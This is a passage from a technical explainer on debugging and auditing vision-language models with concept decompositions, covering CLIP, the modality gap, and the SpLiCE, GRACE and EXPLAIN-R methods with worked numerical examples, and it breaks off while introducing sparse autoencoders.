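# Debugging and auditing vision-language models with concept decompositions

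## Vision-language models, their errors and two ways to explain them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a text fits an image, and others write answers to questions about one. People use them to classify and search pictures, describe scenes and interpret a robot's camera footage. A concept decomposition rewrites a VLM's internal representation of an image as a weighted sum of a few concepts that people can name, such as "glove" or "wheelchair". Researchers use it to find out why a model gave a wrong answer, what a collection of images contains, and how two models differ.

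VLMs often fail on things that people see at a glance. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained one VLM to ask questions that another VLM would get wrong. The targets, Qwen models from Alibaba with 3 to 8 billion parameters, failed on 29% to 54% of the valid questions, depending on which model asked and which answered. These figures don't estimate error rates in ordinary use, because the questioner was rewarded for finding failures, and the automatic judge agreed with human raters on only 75% of the answers they checked. Signs, logos and labels remained hard even for the largest target. Because this kind of search uses only the model's answers, it can show that a model misreads traffic signs, but not whether the model missed the sign, registered it as something else, or registered it correctly and then didn't use it.

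### Models that match and models that write

Many methods for decomposing representations start from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP is a dual encoder, with one network for images and another for texts. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a single vector that represents the whole image or text. Image and text embeddings have the same number of dimensions, so one can compare an image with a text by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

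OpenAI collected 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet. At each training step CLIP processes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in practice) and computes the cosine for all N × N combinations. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ],

where xᵢ is the embedding of image i, yⱼ that of text j, both scaled to length one, and τ is a "temperature" that sets how heavily near misses count. A mirror-image term does the same for each text. The loss falls when the N true pairs point in similar directions and the N² − N false pairs do not.

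To classify a picture, a user embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for every category and picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older standard network, on the ImageNet benchmark this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) notes that the text embeddings act as linear classifiers on image embeddings. Concept decomposition builds on this idea. If the vector for "a photo of a cat" detects cats, the vector for "wheelchair" may measure how strongly an image embedding represents a wheelchair.

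Each encoder processes its input as a sequence. The text encoder splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The usual image encoder, a vision transformer, cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Many authors call these vectors image tokens because the network processes them as it would words. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every vector using information from the others. An extra vector at the start of the sequence, the class token, collects information about the whole image, and its final state provides the image embedding. An activation is the value that an internal unit or direction takes on a given input. The large CLIP encoder examined in *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has 24 layers, and each patch has 1,024 activations at every layer. Lim and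 colleagues found colours and simple textures in the early layers, objects in the middle layers and whole scenes near the end.

A dual encoder can rank texts but cannot write them. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) joined CLIP's image encoder to a language model, Vicuna, and called the result LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant). The image encoder produces a grid of patch vectors Z. A trained matrix W converts them into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words, H = W·Z. The language model receives H together with the tokens of the question and generates the answer one token at a time. Liu and colleagues first trained only W on 595,000 captioned images, then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the language model cannot use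 visual distinctions that CLIP's patch vectors do not carry.

Later versions replace the matrix with a small neural network, as *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes, but keep the layout. Lim and colleagues list Qwen, InternVL and Gemma among the model families that share it. Errors are harder to trace in this layout than in CLIP, where one image embedding determines the outcome. A generative VLM feeds a long sequence of patch vectors into a language model, which mixes them with words over many more layers, and the fault may lie in the encoder, the connection or the language model.

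### One wrong answer

Lim and colleagues showed LLaVA-Next-8B, a later LLaVA model, a photograph of an elderly person standing with a walking frame. When they asked whether the person was sitting or standing, the model answered "sitting". The photograph comes from MMVP, a test set of image pairs that CLIP embeds close together although they visibly differ, so the image encoder is an obvious possible cause of the error.

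Someone debugging this answer might first ask whether it drew on the walking frame, the person's legs, or a chair at the edge of the picture. The location alone does not show what the model represented there, since the patches covering the frame could represent something like "walking frame" or something like "wheelchair". Even if the model misread the frame, that might not have caused the answer. The language model might have produced "sitting" merely because the question mentioned an elderly person, in which case a perfect image encoder would not have helped. In this case, the model attended to a sensible location, the walking frame, but misread it. Concepts for a wheelchair and for sitting were active, and removing them changed the answer to "standing".

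Attribution maps are the standard tool for locating what mattered in an input. They are heatmaps that score how much each part of the input contributed to an output. A concept decomposition approximates the model's representation with a short list of named, weighted concepts. Testing whether a concept caused an output requires an intervention, usually ablation, which sets the concept's weight or activation to zero to see whether the output changes. Masking the walking frame is also an intervention, but a changed answer would show only that the frame mattered, not whether the model represented it as a frame or as a wheelchair.

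### Concepts as directions

A decomposition approximates a representation z by w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ, where each c is the vector of one concept, each w is its weight, and most weights are zero. The sum describes the model only if the model stores concepts as directions whose contributions add up, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit its present popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They also point to the older observation that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman".

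The hypothesis combines claims of different strength. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, separate them by comparing two inputs that differ in a single concept, such as a clean kitchen and the same kitchen dirty. Under *directional* linearity, the embedding always moves along one fixed direction v when the kitchen becomes dirty, though the distance may vary. Under *additive* linearity, it always moves by exactly v. A decomposition with adjustable weights still works if the distance varies, but not if the direction for a concept such as "wheelchair" changes with what else is in the picture.

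A model can represent more concepts than its space has dimensions. A space of 1,024 dimensions has at most 1,024 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and a model can use these as long as few concepts are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that the number of concepts a layer can both store and read out linearly may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

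In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) tested whether VLMs store concepts this way. They placed two images in opposite corners of a blank one, embedded all three with CLIP, and found the weighted sum of the two separate embeddings that best matched the joint one. The average weights were between 0.42 and 0.48 on three image datasets, close to the 0.5 of a plain average. The weighted sum had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the true joint embedding, which is encouraging but leaves roughly two-fifths of that embedding's squared length unexplained. Two pasted pictures are also an easy case, because they don't overlap and interact the way a person and the chair under them do.

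The evidence is largely against the strong version of the hypothesis, which says that models represent *all* features as linear directions. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though it says directions approximate many concepts well. The interpretation of the circles is disputed, however. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that such shapes can emerge when a network compresses features that are themselves one-dimensional.

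The most direct evidence for images comes from Sonthalia and colleagues, who tested 46 vision encoders on ten concepts. Within one kind of image (only handwritten digits, or only raised fingers), they found a consistent direction for a change such as "two to three" in 99.1% of tests. When they applied a direction from one kind of image to another, it beat chance in only 52.2% of tests. This rate ranged from 99.3% for "dog to horse" to 18.3% for "dry to wet". CLIP-type models did better than encoders trained on category labels. Even in CLIP, though, the cosines between a "two to three" direction and the actual changes ran from 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind of image and from 0.08 to 0.29 across kinds. A "sitting" direction found in photographs of people on sofas may therefore register weakly, or not at all, for people in wheelchairs. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite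 only when it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset, and they note that a large share of the literature uses methods that assume linearity.

### The modality gap

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space, each a narrow cone, even though training rewards an image for lying close to its own caption. The paper named this separation the modality gap and measured it as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. On 5,000 captioned photographs, the length of this difference in CLIP was 0.82. By comparison, two embeddings at right angles would be about 1.41 apart, since all of them have length one.

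Liang and colleagues attributed the modality gap to both initialization and training, arguing that two encoders with different random weights begin in different cones and the contrastive loss then keeps them apart. Later work attributes more of the gap to the loss. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, observed a gap even when both encoders processed the same modality. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed them altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The embeddings overlapped at first and separated as soon as training began, provided the temperature was low, as it is in CLIP. They argue that the loss rewards distance between false pairs, and two independent encoders can easily gain some of that distance by moving all of one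 encoder's embeddings away from all of the other's.

The gap does little harm to classification, because a shift common to all texts adds the same amount to every text's score and leaves their order unchanged. It is a serious obstacle for a decomposition that builds an image embedding out of text embeddings, because a sum of text vectors with non-negative weights stays inside the texts' cone and the image lies outside it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average of each kind of embedding before decomposing. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue that images and texts differ in geometry as well as position, so exact reconstruction from text concepts fails even after this correction. They aim instead to preserve the similarities between images. Learning the concept vectors from image activations alone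 avoids the gap, but the vectors then have no names.

### Three tasks

*Debugging one error* starts from an image, a question and a wrong answer. The goal is to find an erroneous activation (a concept that is active although the image does not warrant it) whose removal changes the wrong answer. If the wheelchair concept were active on the walking frame but the model still answered "sitting" without it, the activation would be erroneous but would not be the cause of the wrong answer.

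*Auditing a dataset or domain* starts with many images and no particular error. The auditor runs a model over a dataset, or over images from one field such as medicine, collects the active concepts by class or group, and looks for patterns that should not be there. Auditors often look for spurious correlations, which are associations in the training data that a model uses although they have no real bearing on the task. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small labelled photographs, Bhalla and colleagues found that the concepts "woman" and "swimwear" occur together because many of the pictures of women show them in swimwear. This finding describes the data. To show that a classifier relies on the association, an auditor would have to intervene on the concept or test the classifier on pictures that break the pattern.

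*Comparing two models* means running both on the same images, identifying concepts that only one represents or that the two weight differently, and connecting those differences to differences in their outputs. Each model has its own representation space, so the comparison first needs a way to match directions in one space to directions in the other.

All of this requires access to activations, and ablation also requires changing them during a computation. Commercial services that return only text allow neither. Almost all published work therefore studies open-weight models, whose developers release the trained parameters, as OpenAI did for CLIP and Liu and colleagues did for LLaVA. A developer can also examine its own closed model. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model's text towards the bridge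 by amplifying that direction. Outsiders cannot repeat that experiment or check whether findings from an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA also hold for the closed systems that many people use.

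## Decomposing an embedding into named concepts

One way to get named concepts is to start with a list of words. CLIP embeds words and images in the same space, so a researcher can embed the words, use the resulting vectors as a dictionary (the full set of concept vectors a decomposition can use), and look for a few that add up to an image's embedding. Each concept already has a label, so nobody has to guess from example pictures what a direction stands for. However, this method can only describe an image with the words on its list, even when none of them fits.

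### SpLiCE: a dictionary of caption words

SpLiCE (Bhalla et al.) builds its dictionary from the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of image-text pairs used to train many versions of CLIP. The dictionary contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, such as "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party". Bhalla and colleagues filtered out pornographic and similar material and pruned the list until no two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped any phrase whose embedding nearly matched the average of its two words. They wanted a list that wasn't tailored to a particular task, so that it could describe any image and might reveal associations that a curator would not have thought to include.

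The next step reduces the modality gap. In the COCO dataset of captioned photographs, the average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but about zero between an image and a caption. SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average word embedding from every word embedding, then rescales each vector to length one. To check that this did not discard anything important, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image embedding and got "closeup", "flickr" and "posed", which describe photographs in general. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses the same correction to describe other vision models through CLIP.

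SpLiCE then has to find the weights. Ideally it would find the smallest set of concepts whose weighted sum points almost the same way as the image embedding z. Trying all sets is hopeless, since 15,000 words allow about 10³⁵ combinations of ten. SpLiCE therefore solves an easier problem:

minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight in w at least zero.

The columns of C are the concept vectors, so Cw is their weighted sum and the first term is its squared distance from z. The second term is a penalty equal to 2λ times the total weight, and it sets most weights to exactly zero. Statisticians call this problem the Lasso, and standard software solves it quickly. At the solution, the residual z − Cw has an inner product of exactly λ with each concept in use and at most λ with each of the others, so concepts that only weakly match the residual get zero weight. Bhalla and colleagues chose penalties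 that gave 5 to 20 concepts per image. To turn the weights back into a CLIP embedding, SpLiCE adds the average image embedding to Cw and rescales the result.

The weights cannot be negative because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. Even antonyms do not point in opposite directions in CLIP. Across 71 antonym pairs, the average cosine after centring was 0.14, whereas opposite directions would give −1. Putting "not" in front of a word gave a vector with a cosine of 0.61 to the original. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the reconstruction improved slightly, but the concepts matched people's captions less well.

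### How the penalty can introduce a concept

An invented example with two dimensions and three words shows how the penalty can mislead. Let "walking frame" be (1, 0) and "person" be (0, 1). The image embedding is z = (0.96, 0.28), which is exactly 0.96 walking frame plus 0.28 person. The dictionary also contains "wheelchair" at (0.8, 0.6), between the other two. With λ = 0.1, three candidate decompositions compare as follows.

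| Decomposition | Squared error | Total weight | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 walking frame + 0.28 person | 0 | 1.24 | 0.248 |
| 0.86 walking frame + 0.18 person | 0.020 | 1.04 | 0.228 |
| 0.53 walking frame + 0.41 wheelchair | 0.011 | 0.94 | 0.200 |

The last row is the solution when the dictionary includes "wheelchair". The person has disappeared from the list, and "wheelchair" has nearly half the weight, although it was never in the sum. The middle row is the solution when "wheelchair" is left out of the dictionary.

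The decomposition includes "wheelchair" because it adds less to the total weight than "person" does. Supplying the 0.28 in the second dimension takes a weight of 0.28 on "person" or 0.47 on "wheelchair". But "wheelchair" also supplies 0.37 in the first dimension, which reduces the weight on "walking frame" by the same amount, so the net increase is only 0.09. In general, a penalty on total weight favours concepts that lie between the ones that made up the embedding.

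Lowering λ doesn't solve this. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches 0.59 walking frame plus 0.47 wheelchair, which reproduces z exactly with a total weight of 1.05. Counting concepts wouldn't help, because both exact sums use two. Checking the reconstruction wouldn't help either, because the solution with the wheelchair has a cosine of 0.99999 with z, against 0.997 for the best penalised sum without it. SpLiCE's pruning would keep all three words, since the highest cosine between any two is 0.8.

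When there are more concept vectors than dimensions, many different sums can equal the same embedding, and arithmetic alone cannot determine which one matches the picture. In the example, the right sum is known only because the embedding was built from it.

SpLiCE's main concepts for ImageNet photographs of curly-coated retrievers were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues think this description fits because the breed looks like a black retriever with a poodle's fur. But a person debugging a classifier could easily think "poodle" meant the model had mistaken the breed. Bhalla and colleagues also found that nouns dominate the decompositions, and suggest that a noun can stand in for its properties, as "lemon" can for "yellow" and "fruit".

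If "wheelchair" appears in the decomposition of a photograph of a walking frame, the model may have represented the frame as a wheelchair, or the word may stand in for a mixture of other concepts. A quick first check is to delete the word from the dictionary and solve again. If the fit hardly changes, as in the example, the embedding gives little reason to prefer the decomposition that includes the word.

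### Four conditions for an exact decomposition

Bhalla and colleagues set out when a sparse sum of text embeddings would reproduce an image embedding exactly. They treat an image and its caption as products of the same list of concept amounts, plus incidental factors such as lighting, camera orientation or the choice between synonyms. Four conditions are then sufficient:

1. Each image or text contains only a few concepts.
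2. CLIP's embeddings depend on the concepts and ignore the incidental factors.
3. The embeddings are linear in the concept amounts, so that twice as much of a concept contributes twice the vector and different concepts add up.
4. The image encoder and the text encoder give the same embedding for the same concepts.

The argument starts with condition 2, which removes the incidental factors. Under condition 3, the image embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each concept on its own, and condition 1 keeps that sum short. Condition 4 lets a text vector replace each image vector. The full proof also needs a fifth condition, that the embedding of a single word is the vector for that word's concept alone.

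Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that these conditions hold exactly. Condition 4 fails because of the modality gap, and centring only lines up the averages. They conclude from their reconstruction results that condition 2 fails too. Some of their decompositions also suggest this. One contains "macro shot" and another "blackandwhite bw", so CLIP encodes how a photographer took and processed a picture. The tests with pasted pictures and with different kinds of image showed that condition 3 is an approximation at best.

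The fifth condition is doubtful for anything that takes more than two words to name, such as "red-breasted merganser", a duck species and ImageNet class. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* relies less on single words by averaging the embeddings of several captions that mention a concept.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a useful decomposition may exist even when they don't hold. In that case, only experiments can show how much of the embedding it captures.

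### What SpLiCE keeps and loses

Bhalla and colleagues compared their dictionary with a dictionary of 15,000 random vectors and with dictionaries optimised for reconstruction. They measured the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed embeddings. They also measured zero-shot accuracy, the accuracy of classifying images by comparing their embeddings with those of the class names.

The word dictionary was often no better than the random one at reconstructing embeddings, as measured by cosine similarity. A random dictionary can do fairly well on this measure because, among 15,000 random directions in a space of 512 dimensions, the closest to any given embedding typically has a cosine of about 0.17 with it, and a sum of several gets closer. But the word dictionary gave much higher zero-shot accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues infer that the words capture the meaning in an embedding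 and miss the "noise", such as lighting, that has no bearing on the class.

That explanation is plausible, but the leftover may also contain meaning for which the dictionary has no word. Zero-shot classification is a poor test of this. It compares an embedding only with the text embeddings of class names, so it ignores anything that does not help to separate those classes. Retrieval, where the model must match an image to its caption, is more demanding. In tests by Peirone and colleagues on the Flickr30k photographs, CLIP's original embeddings ranked a correct caption first for 67.2% of images, and SpLiCE's reconstructions did so for 36.4%. On ImageNet classification, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 42.9%. SpLiCE thus kept about 69% of CLIP's accuracy in classification but only 54% in retrieval, which suggests that some of what it discards is useful detail.

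The loss in accuracy also varies between datasets. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, Bhalla and colleagues measured no loss on STL10, a set of simple object photographs, and a drop from 67% to 66% on the scene dataset SUN397. On VOC 2007, another set of object photographs, accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. With 512 concepts per image, SpLiCE matched CLIP on ImageNet, but that is as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions, and too many to use as an explanation.

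In a user study, Bhalla and colleagues also showed participants 20 ImageNet images that the model had classified correctly, each with its top six concepts. Participants rated SpLiCE's concepts as more informative and more relevant to the image than those of two earlier methods. But they could compare the concepts only with the image, not with the embedding. They would rate a list of everything visible highly even if the model had misinterpreted the scene, which is the case that matters for debugging.

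### GRACE: preserving similarities between images

SpLiCE solves a separate problem for each image. GRACE, the method of Peirone and colleagues, trains one small network on many images and then applies it to new ones. CLIP itself stays fixed. GRACE computes a decomposition in four steps:

1. It takes the cosine between the image embedding z and every concept vector. Peirone and colleagues call these cosines the visual evidence.
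2. A small neural network looks at z and produces a number between 0 and 1 for every concept, which multiplies that concept's evidence. This calibration is there because the many near-synonyms in a large vocabulary would otherwise all score well together.
3. A softmax turns the calibrated evidence into weights: it divides each value by a temperature of 0.05, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they sum to one. A lead of 0.1 in evidence becomes a weight about seven times as large.
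4. GRACE forms the weighted sum of the concept vectors and applies a learned orthogonal map Q, which can rotate or reflect the whole set but keeps every angle between concepts.

The result is z̃ = wᵀCQ, where the rows of C are now the concept vectors. The softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a GRACE decomposition is short only in that a few concepts hold most of the weight.

Training does not require z̃ to equal z, which Peirone and colleagues consider out of reach for a sum of text vectors. GRACE instead minimises two losses over a batch of images. The retrieval loss has the same form as CLIP's contrastive loss and rewards each reconstruction for being closer to its own original than to the other originals in the batch. The isometry loss is

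‖Z̃Z̃ᵀ − ZZᵀ‖²,

where the rows of Z are the original embeddings and those of Z̃ the reconstructions, all scaled to length one. Each entry of ZZᵀ is the cosine between two images. If two photographs of walking frames have a cosine of 0.8 in CLIP, their reconstructions should have a cosine of 0.8 as well.

Two further terms shape the weights. One favours decompositions in which a few concepts dominate. The other rewards similar weights for images in the same category and different weights for images in different categories. The categories come from ImageNet's class labels for photographs and from labels such as "cooking" for videos. This second term could make debugging harder, because it pushes the decomposition of an unusual image towards the concepts typical of its class, when the unusual features may be what caused an error.

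The map Q also involves a compromise, because giving it more freedom to move the concept vectors improves the reconstruction but seems to make the weights reflect the words' meanings less closely. Peirone and colleagues tested several kinds of map on videos, measuring how often the reconstructions gave the original answers and how well the concept weights agreed with human judgments of similarity. Without a map, the reconstructions gave the original answer 67.1% of the time, and the correlation with human judgments was 53.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The orthogonal map gave 77.9% and 51.0, and an unrestricted linear map gave 79.9% and 48.3. Even with an orthogonal map, the vector that GRACE adds for "wheelchair" is no longer the one that CLIP's text encoder assigns to the word.

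### EXPLAIN-R: concepts from captions

*Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (Hoang-Xuan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces a third approach, EXPLAIN-R. It trains a surrogate, a substitute representation made of concepts, to reproduce the similarities that CLIP computes between instances. This training produces a score for each concept in an image.

As Peirone and colleagues describe it, EXPLAIN-R gets its initial evidence from a separate captioning model, which writes several captions for each image. The evidence for a concept is how often the word occurs in those captions. The captions may be accurate, but they record what the captioning model recognised, which can differ from what CLIP represents. If the captioning model writes "walker" while CLIP represents the object as a wheelchair, "wheelchair" never becomes a candidate, and the explanation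 leaves out the error that someone debugging CLIP is looking for.

Peirone and colleagues tested this choice by giving EXPLAIN-R the concepts with the highest CLIP cosines in place of the caption words. This considerably improved its results on ImageNet, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of images for which the reconstructed embedding leads to the same answer as the original. Peirone and colleagues call this share faithfulness, following EXPLAIN-R.

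| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original embeddings | 61.9% | n/a |
| SpLiCE | 42.9% | 51.3% |
| EXPLAIN-R with captions | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| EXPLAIN-R with CLIP cosines | 52.5% | 67.7% |
| GRACE | 48.0% | 60.2% |

GRACE is clearly ahead of SpLiCE, but it is behind the modified EXPLAIN-R in both columns. On two other datasets, GRACE had higher faithfulness than the modified EXPLAIN-R, with 41.8% versus 35.0% on Flowers102 and 66.8% versus 61.0% on Food101. The source of the evidence therefore seems to matter at least as much as GRACE's similarity-preserving losses, which probably help most on images unlike those used in training.

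The comparison with SpLiCE isn't quite even, because GRACE had trained on labeled ImageNet images and SpLiCE needs no training. GRACE also used words from ImageNet captions, but the vocabulary explains little of the difference, since GRACE's faithfulness on ImageNet was still 59.9% with a LAION vocabulary like SpLiCE's. GRACE led on Food101 too, where SpLiCE reached 51.8%, so familiarity with the ImageNet classes can't be the whole explanation.

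### Do the weights describe the content?

A reconstruction can give the right answers even if its concept weights make little sense to people, so Peirone and colleagues also tested the weights on ConVisBench, a set of 610 video pairs. Human annotators had rated each pair from 1 to 5 for similarity in main action, subjects, objects, location and order of actions. The researchers correlated these ratings with the distance between the two videos' concept weights. On average, the rank correlation was 50.9 for SpLiCE's weights and 56.3 for GRACE's, on a scale to 100. It was 51.7 for the undecomposed embeddings, which the researchers compared with the videos' captions.

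GRACE's advantage came mainly from location (56.3 against 43.7) and subjects (60.9 against 47.7), while SpLiCE was better on objects (62.1 against 58.6). Part of GRACE's lead may also come from the size of its vocabulary, since it scored 51.0 with 700 concepts instead of about 2,100. The benchmark shows only that the weights track what people notice. Peirone and colleagues say they have not established a causal relation between the concepts and what the model does.

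In another experiment they trained simple linear classifiers to predict a video's scenario, such as cooking or sport, from its concept weights. The classifiers relied on an average of 633 concepts with SpLiCE's weights and 28.5 with GRACE's. These counts describe the classifiers, not the decomposition of a single video. GRACE makes it much easier to see which concepts belong to cooking, but its classifiers performed worse, with a mean average precision of 72.5 against 86.1, so its weights lost some of the information that distinguishes the scenarios. Training with the scenario labels hardly changed these figures, so the shorter lists come from the reconstruction method.

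### Choosing the vocabulary

Adding one word to a dictionary can change the weights of all the others. In the numerical example, including "wheelchair" reduced "walking frame" from 0.86 to 0.53 and removed "person" altogether. Leaving out "walking frame" would be worse, because the solution would then contain only "wheelchair", at 0.84. This could easily happen, since a less common two-word phrase may not be in the dictionary. The only sign would be a larger leftover, with the cosine falling to 0.94, and it would go unnoticed because SpLiCE's reconstructions are usually much poorer than that.

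Averages over many images are less sensitive to the choice of dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues replaced the 10,000 most common words in LAION with the 10,000 most common words in COCO captions and got almost the same accuracy and cosine similarity on CIFAR100. Cutting either list to 5,000 words lowered the accuracy. A dictionary generated by earlier researchers with a language model did worse. Adding the class names to the dictionary helped considerably on ImageNet, where many classes are animal species with long names.

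Peirone and colleagues found much the same for video. They asked GPT-5.4 for an exhaustive list of concepts that might appear in videos of human activities and got 414. GRACE scored 52.3 on ConVisBench with these concepts and 56.3 with the full list from human captions. A pruned list of 343 words scored 51.4, and one of 79 words scored 42.1. A short list can cover most of the broad content, but finer distinctions need more words.

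Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, build the vocabulary from the model's own representations. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of directions from embeddings without using any words. Language models then describe the images that most strongly activate each direction, propose phrases, and rate each phrase by how visible the concept is and how useful it is for the task. Finally, an algorithm adds phrases one at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the reconstruction error and skipping any whose vector is a weighted sum of those already chosen.

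This last rule removes the ambiguity in the numerical example. A two-dimensional space can contain at most two linearly independent vectors, so the list could not include all three of "walking frame", "person" and "wheelchair", and each embedding would have only one exact decomposition. However, the rule does not ensure that the list keeps the right two. If "walking frame" and "wheelchair" had been chosen first, the decomposition would describe every person as some amount of "wheelchair", minus some amount of "walking frame" if the method allows negative weights.

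On ImageNet, Gong and colleagues report a zero-shot accuracy of 72.89% for their reconstructions and 72.90% for the larger CLIP model they started from. Over eleven datasets, the averages were 69.73% and 69.69%. Reconstructing embeddings from words therefore need not reduce accuracy. SpLiCE also matches CLIP when it may use 512 concepts per image, so how much the result helps a reader depends on how many concepts each image requires. The method is also less general because Gong and colleagues choose the phrases separately for each classification task. They also found that accuracy fell when the concepts came from a different image encoder from the one they were explaining, which is a reason to doubt that one list would suit every model.

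### Explaining a single prediction at 60% faithfulness

A faithfulness of 60% on ImageNet means that the reconstructed embedding leads to the same class as the original for about six images in ten, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 classes. Someone summarising thousands of images can tolerate this error rate if the failures do not cluster in one group, but for anyone trying to explain a single prediction, there is a 40% risk, before checking, that the listed concepts lead to a different class.

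The risk may be higher for wrong answers. The published figures allow a rough calculation, assuming that accuracy and faithfulness count the top answer on the same images. CLIP is wrong on 38.1% of them. GRACE is right on 48.0%, so both can be right on at most 48.0%. The two agree on 60.2%, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 12.1%. By similar arithmetic, they can give the same wrong answer on at most 25.1%. GRACE therefore reproduces between 32% and 66% of CLIP's errors. The true figure could well be in the lower part of that range, because a model's errors are often close calls between two classes, and a small change to the embedding can change the answer.

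A user can check any decomposition by classifying the embedding reconstructed from it. If the class differs from CLIP's original answer, the decomposition does not explain that answer.

Agreement is not enough either, because the part of the embedding that the concepts leave out may have decided the original answer. For CLIP, one can measure how much that part contributed. CLIP scores a class by the inner product of the image embedding with the class vector, so the lead of one class over another splits exactly into a share from the reconstruction and a share from the leftover. The reconstruction's share splits further into one contribution per concept, plus one from the average image embedding in SpLiCE's case. Suppose "wheelchair" beats "walking frame" by 0.02, and the listed concepts account for only 0.003 of that lead. The concepts then favor the same class as the full embedding but explain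 only 15% of its lead.

Other researchers define faithfulness more strictly. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) call an explanation faithful if it represents the model's internal computation, and argue that simplifying an explanation for human readers inevitably makes it less faithful. Ozdemir (2026) defines faithfulness as the degree to which the concepts identified as important are causally responsible for the prediction. A decomposition can reproduce every prediction and still be unfaithful under both definitions. In the numerical example, the sum with the wheelchair would give almost the same class scores as the original embedding, although the embedding was made from a walking frame and a person.

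## Learning concepts from a model's activations

One can also learn the dictionary from the model's own activations and name its entries afterwards, instead of starting from a list of words. A learned dictionary can contain directions that no common word describes, and it works at layers where no text embeddings are available. But each name is a guess based on examples and may be wrong.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

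Most recent work learns the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs activations from a few active units out of many. Its encoder turns an activation vector z into a much longer vector h, and its decoder turns h back into an approximation of z:

h = ReLU(W_enc z), ẑ = W_dec h.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the activation of one latent, or candidate concept. The matching column of W_dec is that latent's vector, so ẑ is a weighted sum of concept vectors with non-negative weights, as in SpLiCE. In practice, both layers also add a constant bias vector. An SAE commonly has 8 to 32 times as many latents as z has dimensions.

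Training adjusts both matrices on hundreds of thousands of activations or more to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The two terms, for reconstruction error and total activation, work as in SpLiCE's Lasso. But the SAE also learns the dictionary, and then computes the weights for a new image in one pass. Training also has to limit the length of the concept vectors. Otherwise the network could halve every activation and double every vector, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

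The penalty has a side effect known as shrinkage: it lowers all activations, including those of latents that belong in the sum. Three variants avoid this:

- TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, k per input on average, so a crowded street can use more latents than a blank wall. To explain a single image, one then needs a fixed threshold, or the explanation would depend on the other images in the batch.
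- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Because so many latents compete to activate, some may never do so. TopK SAEs therefore often add an auxiliary loss that uses these latents in a reconstruction, so that training can still update them.

### From a dense vector to two named latents

Suppose a model represents a photograph as z = (1.0, 0.4, −0.1), and an SAE has learned four latents and scores each one by the inner product of that latent's vector with z.

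| Latent | Vector | Score | ReLU with a bias of −0.2 | TopK with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | (0.67, −0.33, −0.67) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | (0.33, −0.67, 0.67) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
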